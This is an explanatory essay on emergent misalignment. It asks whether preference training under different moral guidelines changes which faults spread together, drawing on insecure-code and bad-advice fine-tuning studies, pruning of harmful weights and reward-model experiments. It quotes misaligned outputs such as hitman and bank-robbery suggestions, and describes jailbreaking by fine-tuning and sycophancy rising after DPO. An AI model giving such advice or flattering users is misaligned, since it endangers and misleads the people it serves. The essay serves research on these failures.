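# Would preference training on different moral guidelines produce different clusters of generalized misbehaviour?

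## How training on one fault spreads to others

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears in a language model after further training on one narrow kind of fault. Researchers at the nonprofit Truthful AI and elsewhere first described it in February 2025, after they trained a chatbot to write insecure computer code and found that it would also recommend murder and praise Nazis. Other groups soon got similar results by training models on bad medical advice and bad car repair advice. The training examples contained nothing about murder or Nazis, so something must already have linked these faults to insecure code, and researchers disagree about what. One possibility is the moral training that turns a raw model into a polite assistant. That training teaches a model to avoid many harms at once, which may link them together. If it does, a model trained on different moral guidelines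 would misbehave in a different pattern.

### The stages of training

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, the first and longest stage, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The developers of Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, published the data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. The developers deliberately included some instructions and worked reasoning in that second mix, so the boundary between pretraining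 and later training is not sharp.

Pretraining produces a base model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a researcher's guide, explains that base models treat instructions "as text to complete rather than commands to execute". If asked how to copy a file, a base model may reply with three more questions about files, as if continuing a page from a help forum.

Post-training is everything that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. It starts with instruction training, also called supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect requests with good answers and train the model to predict the answers. Olmo 3 Instruct, the version built for ordinary conversation, had 2,152,112 prompts at this stage. Preference training came next, with 259,922 prompts, followed by a round of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives a score for each and shifts towards the ones that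 scored well. For the largest Olmo 3 reasoning model, post-training took about nine days, compared with 47 for the earlier stages. Moral instruction is only a small part of post-training. The datasets that Ettinger and colleagues list under safety supply roughly a tenth of the preference prompts, and the rest is mostly chat, mathematics, code and science.

### What a preference pair teaches

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one of them marked as better. Suppose a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. One answer names an app that will do it. The other advises against it because it would invade the neighbour's privacy and could lead to legal trouble. A developer who wants a harmless assistant marks the second answer as better.

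In the older way of using such judgments, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) set out for OpenAI's InstructGPT, people ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. The developers trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict the rankings, and then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers with high predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the reward model. Their method, DPO, adjusts the language model directly so as to minimise this quantity, the loss:

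$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad \text{where} \quad g(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the dispreferred one (the letters stand for "win" and "lose").
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of such triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it.
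- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability in a frozen reference copy, normally the model as it stood after instruction training.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the method holds the model close to the reference copy.
- $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1.

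The fraction in $g(y)$ measures how much more probable an answer has become since preference training began. It starts at 1 for both answers, so $g$ is zero for both, and the loss for the pair is $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2$, about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the hacking tip, the expression inside $\sigma$ rises to about 0.14 and the loss falls to about 0.63.

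The formula assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' hidden rewards. Rafailov and colleagues proved that $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ can replace the reward, up to a term that is the same for both answers and so cancels. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, and the step is larger when the model currently ranks the two in the wrong order.

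The loss uses only two texts and a label for which one was preferred, not the reason for the preference, such as privacy or the law. The refusal is lawful, but it is also longer and more disapproving than the hacking tip, and a single pair can't establish which of these differences the model should carry over to other prompts. Many pairs narrow the possibilities, though not always to the difference the developer intended. Ettinger and colleagues found that preferred answers in their data tended to be longer and that models often learned to write longer answers as well as better ones, so they filtered their chat pairs to limit the difference in length. Flattery is a more worrying case. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 sycophantically agreed with users at each training stage,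 and found that the rate more than doubled after DPO. In about 125,000 of the DPO pairs, the preferred answer was the one from a large model and the rejected answer came from a small one, with no judgment about flattery. Training on these pairs alone raised the rate more than training on pairs that a GPT model had judged.

### From written guidelines to training data

Preference training requires a person or a model to judge which answer is better. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method, developed at the AI company Anthropic, in which a language model does much of the judging by applying a written list of principles. The wifi example comes from this paper. The researchers let a model trained only to be helpful give the bad answer, then asked it to identify ways in which that answer was "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal"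 and to rewrite it without those faults. They used the rewritten answers as demonstrations for supervised training, but an original and its revision also make a natural preference pair.

In the second step, Bai and colleagues gave a separate model a conversation, two candidate answers labelled A and B, and one of 16 principles drawn at random, for example to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The probabilities the model gave to A and B became the label. Bai and colleagues made 182,831 comparisons about harm this way and combined them with 135,296 human judgments of helpfulness to train a preference model. They then finished with reinforcement learning.

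That critique request groups racism, danger and lawbreaking in one sentence, as things to remove together. Many of the 16 principles also describe harm in general terms. The resulting training data therefore gives very different wrongs the same verdict, which makes it initially plausible that post-training bundles harms.

Because the principles are ordinary text, a developer can replace them without changing the rest of the training procedure. Anthropic (2023) did this with 75 principles drawn from public input, including an instruction to choose the response "that is most fair and impartial". In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote eleven constitutions of about ten first-person statements each. A teacher model given the constitution wrote the preferred answers, and the model being trained wrote the dispreferred ones without it. The researchers then used DPO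 to train the model on these pairs. One of the eleven constitutions describes a saboteur who hides malice in helpful-sounding advice, so the procedure doesn't depend on the guidelines being good.

*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has the neatest design for comparing moralities. It used critique and revision under four constitutions to produce four sets of answers to the same prompts. Three constitutions came from the main traditions of Western ethics, which judge conduct by consequences, duties or virtues, and the fourth described an assistant wholly subordinate to human authority. One prompt asks whether morning or night is better for robbing a convenience store. The helpful-only model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, starts weighing traffic and security cameras, while the revised answer is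 a refusal. Del Pinal and colleagues trained on the answers as demonstrations rather than preference pairs, but critique and revision could supply either.

Current practice has moved some way from short lists. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Anthropic says that it explains the reasons behind those values, whereas its predecessor was a list of standalone principles. Claude models use the constitution to generate training data for later models, including "rankings of possible responses", so written guidelines still inform preference data.

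### The insecure-code experiment

The Truthful AI group discovered this effect by accident while studying whether models can describe their own acquired habits, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). A model trained on risky choices had called itself "bold". A model trained on insecure code reasonably rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100, but it also rated its own alignment with human values at only 40. Computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley suggested asking it for a napalm recipe. The model refused, but it gave alarming answers when the researchers asked harmless questions, such as what to do when bored.

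Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had already been through post-training, on 6,000 examples. In each, a user asks for a simple piece of code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. For example, when asked for a function that copies a file, the assistant writes one that also lets anyone on the machine alter the copy. After this training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out tasks, as expected.

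They then asked it eight open-ended questions, none about code, many times each. An unmodified GPT-4o scored each answer for harm and discarded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. It suggested a hitman to a user fed up with their husband, and expired pills from the medicine cabinet to a bored user. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer model, and almost zero for weaker models. The 20% figure comes from hand-picked questions, and Quanta Magazine reports 5.9% for a larger set.

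Betley and colleagues ran three comparisons to find out what in the data caused the misalignment. In the first, they kept the format of the examples but made the code secure. The misalignment disappeared, so neither training on code nor narrow fine-tuning can be the cause by itself.

In the second comparison, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the user asked for it openly and gave a reason, such as teaching a class about security. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025), who supervised the project, reports "basically no misalignment" from this model either. Training on vulnerable code is therefore not enough by itself to make a model misaligned. It seems to matter that the assistant gives the code to a user who doesn't know what is wrong with it, and Betley and colleagues suggest that the spread depends on the assistant's perceived intent in the training examples.

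A third explanation, that the insecure code merely wore away the model's safety training, does not fully account for the results. To test it, the researchers fine-tuned another model to comply with harmful requests, a procedure known as jailbreaking. The jailbroken model helped with harmful requests but seldom gave malicious answers to innocent questions. The insecure-code model gave such answers more often, but still refused most openly harmful requests.

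These are good controls, and they rule out the dull explanations. The more interesting explanation, that the model picked up on bad intent, is incomplete. It assumes that bad intent towards a novice programmer and admiration for Nazis were already close together somewhere in the model, and the experiment cannot show how they came to be.

A second dataset contained no code. Betley and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue 14,927 number sequences, then deleted the prompt and trained a fresh copy on the numbers alone. The sequences often featured numbers with ugly associations, such as 666 and 911. The resulting model also gave misaligned answers, especially when the questions were formatted like the training data. Training on numbers generated with no special prompt, or with a prompt to be helpful, had almost no such effect. This result is weaker than the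 one with code because it depends on the format of the questions, but it shows that the narrow fault need not be a harmful act in any ordinary sense.

### What counts as a cluster

Here, a cluster of misbehaviour means a set of faults that all become more common when a model is trained on any one of them. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When they asked it for quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank, followed by a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. They repeated this with wrong answers in seven other fields, including health, law and mathematics. Wrong answers in all eight fields produced broad misalignment to a similar degree, while correct answers did not. The faults also recede together when a misaligned model is trained on good examples.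 In a model trained on insecure code, 200 benign examples were enough to suppress the misalignment completely.

It is harder to tell where the cluster ends. The insecure-code model's refusal to explain napalm suggests that complying with dangerous requests lies mostly outside it, even though the usual guidelines forbid that as firmly as they forbid advice to hire a hitman. So a cluster does not include everything that post-training forbids. Its contents also depend on how researchers define misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues counted malice towards humans and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, but not a wish for more power alone. A fault cannot appear in any cluster if the test questions do not cover it or the judging model does not classify it as a fault.

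Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the spread of misbehaviour as broad but uneven across test questions. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four kinds of task (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They trained a model on bad answers in one of the twelve combinations at a time and tested it on all twelve. Misbehaviour spread easily from one topic to another and less easily from one task to another, though it spread strongly in both directions between advice and tutoring. A table of such results, with a row for each fault trained and a column for each fault measured, is called a transfer matrix, and a cluster appears in it as a block of high numbers. A low number may only mean that the test prompts left little room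 for harm, as Askin and colleagues point out about requests to summarise a passage of mathematics.

Their rows and columns are topics and tasks. To answer the question about guidelines, they would have to be kinds of wrongdoing, such as cruelty, cheating, disloyalty, disrespect for elders and breaking a food taboo. The familiar cluster, which links bad car advice with bank robbery and praise for Nazis, comes from models whose developers share a broadly similar list of things to avoid. Suppose the developers had instead ranked insolence to a parent alongside assault and seen little wrong in an unscrupulous business deal. If post-training builds the cluster, training their model on bad car advice should make it insolent, and perhaps leave its business ethics unchanged. If the links come from pretraining text, the same training should still lead to bank robbery and praise for Nazis, whatever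 the guidelines say. The "cluster" may also be a loose collection of changes, in which case there was no single thing for the guidelines to build. Betley and colleagues also found misalignment spreading in a base model, which counts against the idea that any spread requires post-training, but leaves open whether other guidelines would have changed which faults appeared.

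## The case that post-training ties harms together

The idea that post-training builds the cluster appeared within days of the first results. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who writes a newsletter about AI, collected the early reactions in *On Emergent Misalignment*. The entrepreneur Emmett Shear thought the insecure-code model was not evil in any deep way: "it's just inverting all the specific prohibitions it's been given". Colin Fraser, a data scientist, pointed out that OpenAI had tuned GPT-4o both to write secure code and to avoid telling people to overdose on sleeping pills. Training it on insecure code is then a way of telling it to do the opposite of what its earlier training asked. Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future, was struck by how stereotyped the bad answers were. To Sandberg they suggested movement along "a vector opposite to typical RLHF training aims", followed by a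 persona to match. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the older form of preference training.)

Shear's version fails if taken literally. The prohibition on explaining how to make napalm is among the firmest, and the insecure-code model mostly followed it. A list of separate prohibitions also doesn't explain why reversing one should reverse the others. Fraser and Sandberg come closer to explaining this, because in both accounts the model learns something more general than a list.

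The strongest version of the argument starts from the fact that preference training marks very different faults the same way, as rejected responses, without giving reasons. A model that must avoid thousands of faults could learn to avoid each one separately, or it could learn a single tendency to avoid whatever the guidelines rule out. The single tendency takes fewer changes to the model's parameters, so training should favour it. When someone later trains the model to commit one of those faults, weakening the shared tendency again takes the fewest parameter changes, and it makes every fault that depended on that tendency more likely.

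### Two claims of different strength

The view that post-training ties harms together may mean either of two things. The necessity claim is that harms would not spread to one another at all without post-training. One base model in which harms do spread, such as the one Betley and colleagues reported, is enough to refute it. The weaker shaping claim is that post-training changes which harms spread together, or how strongly. This can be true even if pretraining already links many harms.

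Different guidelines would produce different clusters only if post-training changes *which* faults increase together. The shaping claim could also be read more weakly, as saying that post-training changes only how much they increase. For example, post-training might double every number in the transfer matrix without changing the pattern. Emergent misalignment would then be more severe, but a model trained on Confucian guidelines would still go wrong in the same way as one trained on Californian guidelines, only more or less often.

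### The mechanism in a toy network

A network small enough to work by hand shows how the tying could happen. It has two layers. The first turns a prompt that invites fault $k$ into a short list of numbers, $u_k$. The second layer has a single list of weights, $v$, which it applies to every prompt. The tendency to avoid fault $k$ is

$$f_k = v\cdot u_k ,$$

where the dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Let the probability that the network avoids the fault be $\sigma(f_k)$, with $\sigma$ the logistic function from the DPO loss. At $f_k=0$ it commits the fault half the time.

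Preference training lowers the loss $-\log\sigma(f_k)$ for every prohibited fault. The gradient of $f_k$ with respect to $u_k$ is simply $v$, so each training step adds some positive multiple of $v$ to $u_k$. That is true of every prohibited fault, whatever it is about. If training adds $\eta v$ to both $u_j$ and $u_k$, where $\eta$ is the total size of the push, their inner product becomes

$$(u_j+\eta v)\cdot(u_k+\eta v) = u_j\cdot u_k + \eta\,(f_j+f_k) + \eta^2\,(v\cdot v),$$

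with $f_j$ and $f_k$ at their starting values. If these are zero or positive, the inner product must grow. Two faults that had nothing in common now share a component along $v$. (Real training would move $v$ as well. Holding it still keeps the arithmetic short.)

Suppose $v=(1,0,0,0)$ and the three faults start out with no overlap. The guidelines prohibit faults 1 and 2 and don't cover fault 3. Preference training adds $2v$ to $u_1$ and $u_2$. Fine-tuning the network to commit fault 1 then moves $v$ by $-\delta u_1$, so the tendency to avoid any fault $k$ falls by $\delta\,(u_1\cdot u_k)$. With $\delta=0.25$, $v$ becomes $(0.5,-0.25,0,0)$.

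| Fault | $u_k$ before preference training | $u_k$ after | $f_k$ after | $f_k$ once fault 1 is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (prohibited) | (0,1,0,0) | (2,1,0,0) | 2 | 0.75 |
| 2 (prohibited) | (0,0,1,0) | (2,0,1,0) | 2 | 1 |
| 3 (not prohibited) | (0,0,0,1) | (0,0,0,1) | 0 | 0 |

The network commits fault 2 about 12% of the time before the fine-tuning and 27% after it, although no example in the fine-tuning data involved fault 2. The rate of fault 3 does not change. If the guidelines had prohibited faults 1 and 3 instead, fault 3 would have become more common and the rate of fault 2 would have stayed the same. In its interesting form, the shaping claim predicts that changing the list of prohibitions changes which faults rise together.

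The toy network also develops faults in the same order as real models. As $\delta$ grows, $f_1$ reaches zero at 0.4 and $f_2$ at 0.5, so the fault the network is trained on appears before the other one. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models fine-tuned on insecure code for 40 steps became misaligned on unrelated questions, but stopping at step 8 preserved their performance on the task without the misalignment.

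This arithmetic works whether or not preference training produced the overlap. Suppose the pretraining text condemns faults 1 and 2 in the same words, so the network starts post-training with $u_1=(2,1,0,0)$ and $u_2=(2,0,1,0)$. Reversing fault 1 then lowers $f_2$ from 2 to 1, as before. Inherited overlap can also affect a fault that no guideline mentions. If $u_3$ had been $(0,1,0,1)$, it would have shared an entry with $u_1$ unrelated to the original $v$, and $f_3$ would have dropped by 0.25. Researchers therefore can't tell where the overlap came from by looking at the spread of misbehaviour in a finished assistant. They have to compare models before and after post-training, or change the guidelines and see what happens.

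### Weights that different harms share

The most detailed comparison of that kind comes from Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*. They looked for the individual weights that a model relies on when it writes harmful answers, removed them, and measured what the model could no longer do. To find them, they took a set of harmful requests with harmful answers and computed, for each weight $W$, the score

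$$I(W) = W\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial W},$$

where $L$ is the negative log-probability of the harmful answer. Setting a weight to zero changes $L$ by roughly $-I(W)$, so a strongly negative score marks a weight that helps to produce the answer. Orgad and colleagues then struck from the list every weight that also mattered for ordinary instructions, and set the rest to zero.

Only about 0.0005% of the parameters were left, or some 40,000 in a model with 8 billion. Removing them made the models' answers much less harmful, even in conditions where the models would otherwise have complied, and left most other abilities largely intact. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect. By contrast, removing the weights behind trivia answers damaged the rest of the model roughly in proportion to the loss of factual knowledge.

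The experiment most relevant to clusters tested whether removing the weights for one kind of harm also reduced other kinds. The researchers sorted requests into categories such as malware, hate speech, physical harm, privacy violations and adult content. For each pair of categories, they excluded requests that belonged to both, then identified the weights for one category, removed them, and tested the model on the other. Removing the malware weights substantially reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, and the other pairs showed the same pattern. The sets of weights for different harms also overlapped with each other, but hardly at all with the weights for trivia. These results form a kind of transfer matrix, although they show what happens when a harmful behaviour is removed rather than trained in.

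Orgad and colleagues call this shared mechanism an artifact of alignment training, their term for the part of post-training that teaches a model to avoid harm. As evidence, they compare pretrained models with their post-trained versions. The table gives the largest cut in harmfulness they could achieve by removing weights while lowering accuracy on trivia questions by no more than five percentage points.

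| Model | Pretrained | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.5% | 92.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.3% | 65.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 93.5% | 96.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 93.4% | 94.0% |

The difference is large in Llama but close to nothing in the two Qwen models, which fits poorly with the statement that post-trained versions do substantially better in every family. Orgad and colleagues note that the pretrained Qwen models already refuse many harmful requests, and suggest that their pretraining data contained examples of refusals. This is plausible, but it makes the Qwen results weak evidence for either side. The Mistral result is hard to interpret for a different reason. Its post-trained version had instruction training but no explicit safety training, yet most of the gain still appeared.

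The developers of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 released checkpoints from every stage of training, which allows a more detailed comparison. Before post-training, the reduction in harmfulness on the same measure was 37.1% at the end of the main pretraining run, 46.4% after the second data mix and 70.4% after a further stage that taught the model to handle long documents. The reduction was 82.4% after instruction training and 98.0% after DPO.

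Some of this only reflects refusals, because the model declines more often once the harmful weights are removed. Orgad and colleagues therefore repeated the test after removing the tendency to refuse. The reduction was then only 38.5% for the checkpoint after instruction training, against 83.1% for the DPO checkpoint. So harmful writing seems to become separable at the preference-training stage in a way that isn't explained by refusal alone. This is the best evidence in the paper for the post-training view, but it depends on how much lost ability is allowed. If the model may lose a tenth of its trivia score, the reductions are close, at 29.2% for the instruction-trained checkpoint and 36.6% for the DPO checkpoint. If it may lose a fifth, they are 40.2% and 94.0%.

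It is also unclear what in the DPO stage would cause the change, since most of Olmo 3's preference data has nothing to do with safety. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that a more controlled study is needed to establish whether DPO or something else is responsible.

### Separable is not the same as tied together

These measurements don't establish that post-training ties harms to one another. The comparison of pretrained and post-trained models measures how cleanly harmful writing can be separated from benign skills, and a model could have that separation without its harms being tied together, or the reverse. Malware and hate speech might depend on separate sets of weights, each easy to remove. Or they might share nearly all their weights, with those weights also supporting ordinary programming and prose. A base model could well fit this second description. Removing its harmful weights would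 also do a lot of damage to benign skills, as Orgad and colleagues observed in Llama and Mistral, yet its harms might be tied together as tightly as in any assistant.

The cross-category experiment, which tests whether the weights for one harm affect another, does measure ties between harms, but Orgad and colleagues report it only for three post-trained models, Llama 3.1 8B and the two sizes of Qwen 2.5. The overlaps between sets of weights come from the same three models. Without the same results for a pretrained model, the claim that post-training created the sharing is a guess. It would not be hard to repeat the procedure on the Olmo 3 checkpoints, category by category, to see whether the malware weights start to affect hate speech at the DPO stage or did so all along.

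The connection to emergent misalignment has a similar weakness. Orgad and colleagues write in their abstract that compression, the packing of harmful abilities into a few shared weights, "explains emergent misalignment". If they are right, removing those weights before the narrow fine-tuning should prevent the misalignment from spreading. They tested this with bad medical advice, reckless advice on extreme sports and risky financial advice. They report in an appendix that removing the weights for harmful answers lowered the rate of emergent misalignment only occasionally, and much less than another intervention did.

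In the other intervention, Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples of bad advice in one field, had it answer 1,000 further prompts, and used those answers to find the weights behind bad advice. They removed these weights from the original model and then fine-tuned it. Misalignment outside the field fell substantially, and in most conditions it fell about as much when the weights came from a different field. So bad medical advice and bad financial advice seem to depend on shared weights. But these appear to be different from the weights a model uses to answer a request for malware, and they conclude that complying with harmful requests and emergent misalignment are probably distinct phenomena.

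The comparison across training stages used the harmful-request weights, so it doesn't show when the bad-advice weights came to be shared. This gap matters a good deal for the post-training view, because emergent misalignment seems to depend mostly on the bad-advice weights.

Even within the first bundle, harms share only part of their internal representation. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) examined 11 risk categories in three instruction-tuned models and subtracted the component common to all 11 from each category's representation. The remainders still carried information about harm in some categories but not in others. Steering a model with these remainders also strengthened the general harm signal in later layers, even though they had no overlap with that signal in the layer where they were added. A deep network can therefore link two faults in later layers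 even if they look unrelated in an earlier one, which the toy network cannot do because it has only a single point of contact.

### A general preference that arrives with DPO

Stronger evidence for the shaping claim came in September 2026. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) used a test that Anthropic had devised for one of its own models. In the test, a user writes that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks to ask for, one harmless and one harmful, and the message breaks off just before the result. Nothing in the text favours heads or tails, so if the model gives a higher probability to whichever side leads to the harmless task, it has a preference that affects even its predictions about someone else's coin flip.

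Nguyen paired each of ten harmless tasks with each of ten harmful ones, which ranged from purchase fraud to denying atrocities, and varied their order and which side of the coin each was assigned to, giving 400 prompts. The score is the average probability of the harmless result minus that of the harmful one, so a fair coin scores zero. Base models scored near zero at almost every size, but most post-trained models did not. Qwen 2.5 14B scored 0.66, which means it gave the harmless result an average probability of about 83%, while Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.08.

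The Olmo models again show when the change happens. The score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct stayed flat through instruction training and jumped at DPO. The Think version, which is built for long reasoning, provides a control that the pruning study lacked. It went through the same stages but never acquired the preference. Its DPO pairs compare a strong reasoner's work with a weak one's, whereas the Instruct pairs rank answers in conversation. So the content of the preference data seems to matter, and DPO is not enough by itself.

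Nguyen then tested models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad advice. In Llama 3.1 8B, bad financial advice lowered the score from 0.08 to −0.17 and bad sports advice lowered it to −0.14, so the model now leaned towards the harmful task. Bad medical advice removed its original preference. In the Qwen models the score fell but stayed positive, and it fell least in the largest model. The user turns in the fine-tuning data were ordinary, harmless questions, with nothing to suggest that users want harmful things.

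This is close to the pattern in the toy network. One preference covers unlike harms, appears during preference training on conduct, and is weakened or reversed by narrow training on a single fault. A defender of the rival view might caution against relying on this result too heavily, because a coin flip isn't misbehaviour and the test yields one number, whereas a transfer matrix has many. Training the Think model on the same bad advice would be more informative. If narrow fine-tuning does its damage by reversing this preference, a model without the preference should misbehave less broadly. Nguyen tested bad-advice versions of only Llama and Qwen.

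Defenders of the post-training view can also cite *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which describes four models whose pretraining differed in how AI appeared in the text. One of them saw extra material about well-behaved AI. After post-training, the models differed in how often they misbehaved. But all four became misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on each of three bad-advice datasets, and the extra material gave no protection. If stories about wicked machines tied the harms together, changing those stories should have made some difference. This counts against the version of the pretraining account that relies on such stories, but not against the whole account, because the models still read ordinary human writing about crime, cruelty and disapproval.

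### Preference for harm in reward models

If preference training ties harms together, the effect should be strongest in a network whose only purpose is to represent preferences. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) looked for emergent misalignment in reward models. They started with two, built on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, that other researchers had trained on 26 million preference pairs. They fine-tuned each on 1,000 pairs from a single field, either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer marked as the better one. In one pair, a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old's first seizure with a fever. The sound answer is that a doctor should see the child that day, while the harmful answer, marked as better, is that there is usually no need to hurry.

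The researchers tested the result on 799 new pairs of answers from eight fields, written by a different language model so that the reward model could not just recognise a style. Before the fine-tuning, the Llama-based reward model preferred the harmful answer in none of the pairs. After the medical training, it preferred the harmful answer in 87.6% of them. For the financial training, the paper gives 95.5% in one place and 97.6% in another. The effect extended to home repair, law and career advice, and was weakest for relationships, where the medically trained model chose the harmful answer 55% of the time. The two models lost only about five points on a general benchmark, so they had not simply broken down.

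The best part of the design is the control, another copy that Puri and Prakash trained on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was preferred. It preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of the test pairs, and in 22% of the medical ones. The researchers suggest this is because the polite answers, like the harmful ones, tended to be vaguer and more reassuring. On pairs built for the eight open-ended questions of Betley and colleagues, the control almost never preferred the harmful answer.

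The harmful training generalized less evenly across those questions. When asked about a user who is fed up with their husband, the model trained on financial advice preferred the harmful answer 90% of the time. It preferred the harmful answer only 3% of the time on the question about historical figures, where the insecure-code model is liable to praise Nazis. The average across all eight questions was 16.9% for the model trained on medical advice and 36.9% for the one trained on financial advice. So training on bad advice in one field readily leads to bad advice in another, but much less readily to the more shocking behaviour that made emergent misalignment famous.

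Reward models also offer a way to check the toy network, because their last step has the same form. A reward model computes a reward $r = w\cdot h$, where $h$ is the internal representation of the prompt and answer at the final token and $w$ is a fixed-length list of weights. In the toy network, reversing a fault changed the shared weights $v$ at the end. In the real reward models, $w$ hardly changed, although training could have changed it, and the representations moved instead. In the Llama-based model, the angle between sound and harmful answers shrank from 27.6° to about 3.5°, and then harmful answers moved to just over one degree closer to $w$ than sound ones. In the polite control, the angle shrank in the same way, but harmful answers did not end up closer to $w$. The shared part that changes must therefore lie in earlier layers, and it is better to treat the toy network's $v$ as representing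 any weights that many faults have in common.

Puri and Prakash also trained the underlying language models on the same 1,000 pairs. After DPO, the Llama model gave the harmful answer the higher probability between 66.8% and 71.2% of the time, up from 24.8%. For Qwen3, the figure rose only from 22.5% to about 30%. The reward models, which had received far more preference training, shifted toward preferring harmful answers much more easily.

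That is what the post-training view would predict, but other factors could also explain the result. A reward model outputs a single number, so all its judgments, whether about seizures or pensions, must be expressed on the same scale. This may cause some of the spread. Both reward models also started as instruction-tuned language models, so they inherited any overlap that came from pretraining or instruction tuning. A better test would be to train a reward model directly from a base model, using preference data that leaves out one field, and see whether the spread reaches that field.

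When the models trained with DPO wrote their own answers to the open-ended questions, none of the 800 answers was misaligned. Ordinary supervised training on the harmful answers alone produced misaligned answers at rates between 1.2% and 8%. A model can evidently learn to rank harmful advice higher without starting to give it, which counts against the expectation that preference data would readily cause emergent misalignment.

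### Mowshowitz's objections

In February 2025, Mowshowitz called the post-training explanation the obvious hypothesis but decided against it. One reason was that many of the model's evil acts were things nobody had needed to tell GPT-4o not to do. The number sequences are the clearest case, since presumably no guideline forbids writing 666. If the model were reversing its instructions, it should reverse only what they covered.

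Fraser wondered whether OpenAI had in fact steered ChatGPT away from sinister numbers, which is possible but seems ad hoc. Mowshowitz gave a better explanation. GPT-4o may have learned to do good things rather than bad ones, and also learned that certain things are examples of each. Training on insecure code would then reverse the first lesson, and the model would apply the reversal to anything that seems to belong with the examples. The AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, saying that the model has "a central good-evil discriminator" and that the fine-tuning retrained it to be evil.

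Some independent evidence suggests that a moral direction in a model can affect things no guideline covers. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked language models to rate sentences for grammar alone. On a scale from −10 to 10, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave −3.77 to a grammatically flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water in drought-hit villages. People who rated the same set of sentences kept grammar and morality separate. Many models also judged an object to be worth less when it appeared next to a wrongdoing. When the researchers reversed the models' internal direction for moral value, the ratings of grammar and price became more accurate, so that direction had been interfering with them. No developer trains a model to rate immoral sentences as ungrammatical. If moral value affects grammar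 ratings anyway, it could also affect how a model treats the number 666.

The reply works, but it weakens the post-training view. For a model to extend "bad" to things that nobody prohibited, it must already have an idea of what else is bad, which it can only have learned from pretraining text. Cho and colleagues found that the size of the leak correlated with model family rather than parameter count, which suggests that something in how each developer trains matters, but doesn't show at which stage. Mowshowitz reached a similar position, in which the model turns against norms in general rather than its instructions in particular. The necessity claim is therefore hard to maintain, but the shaping claim is more defensible because post-training could still determine how much of the model's conduct depends on the general idea of badness.

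Post-training also teaches a model many habits that are neither good nor evil, such as answering the question and keeping to the role of an assistant. Mowshowitz's other objection is that reversing post-training should reverse these habits too, and he did not think it did.

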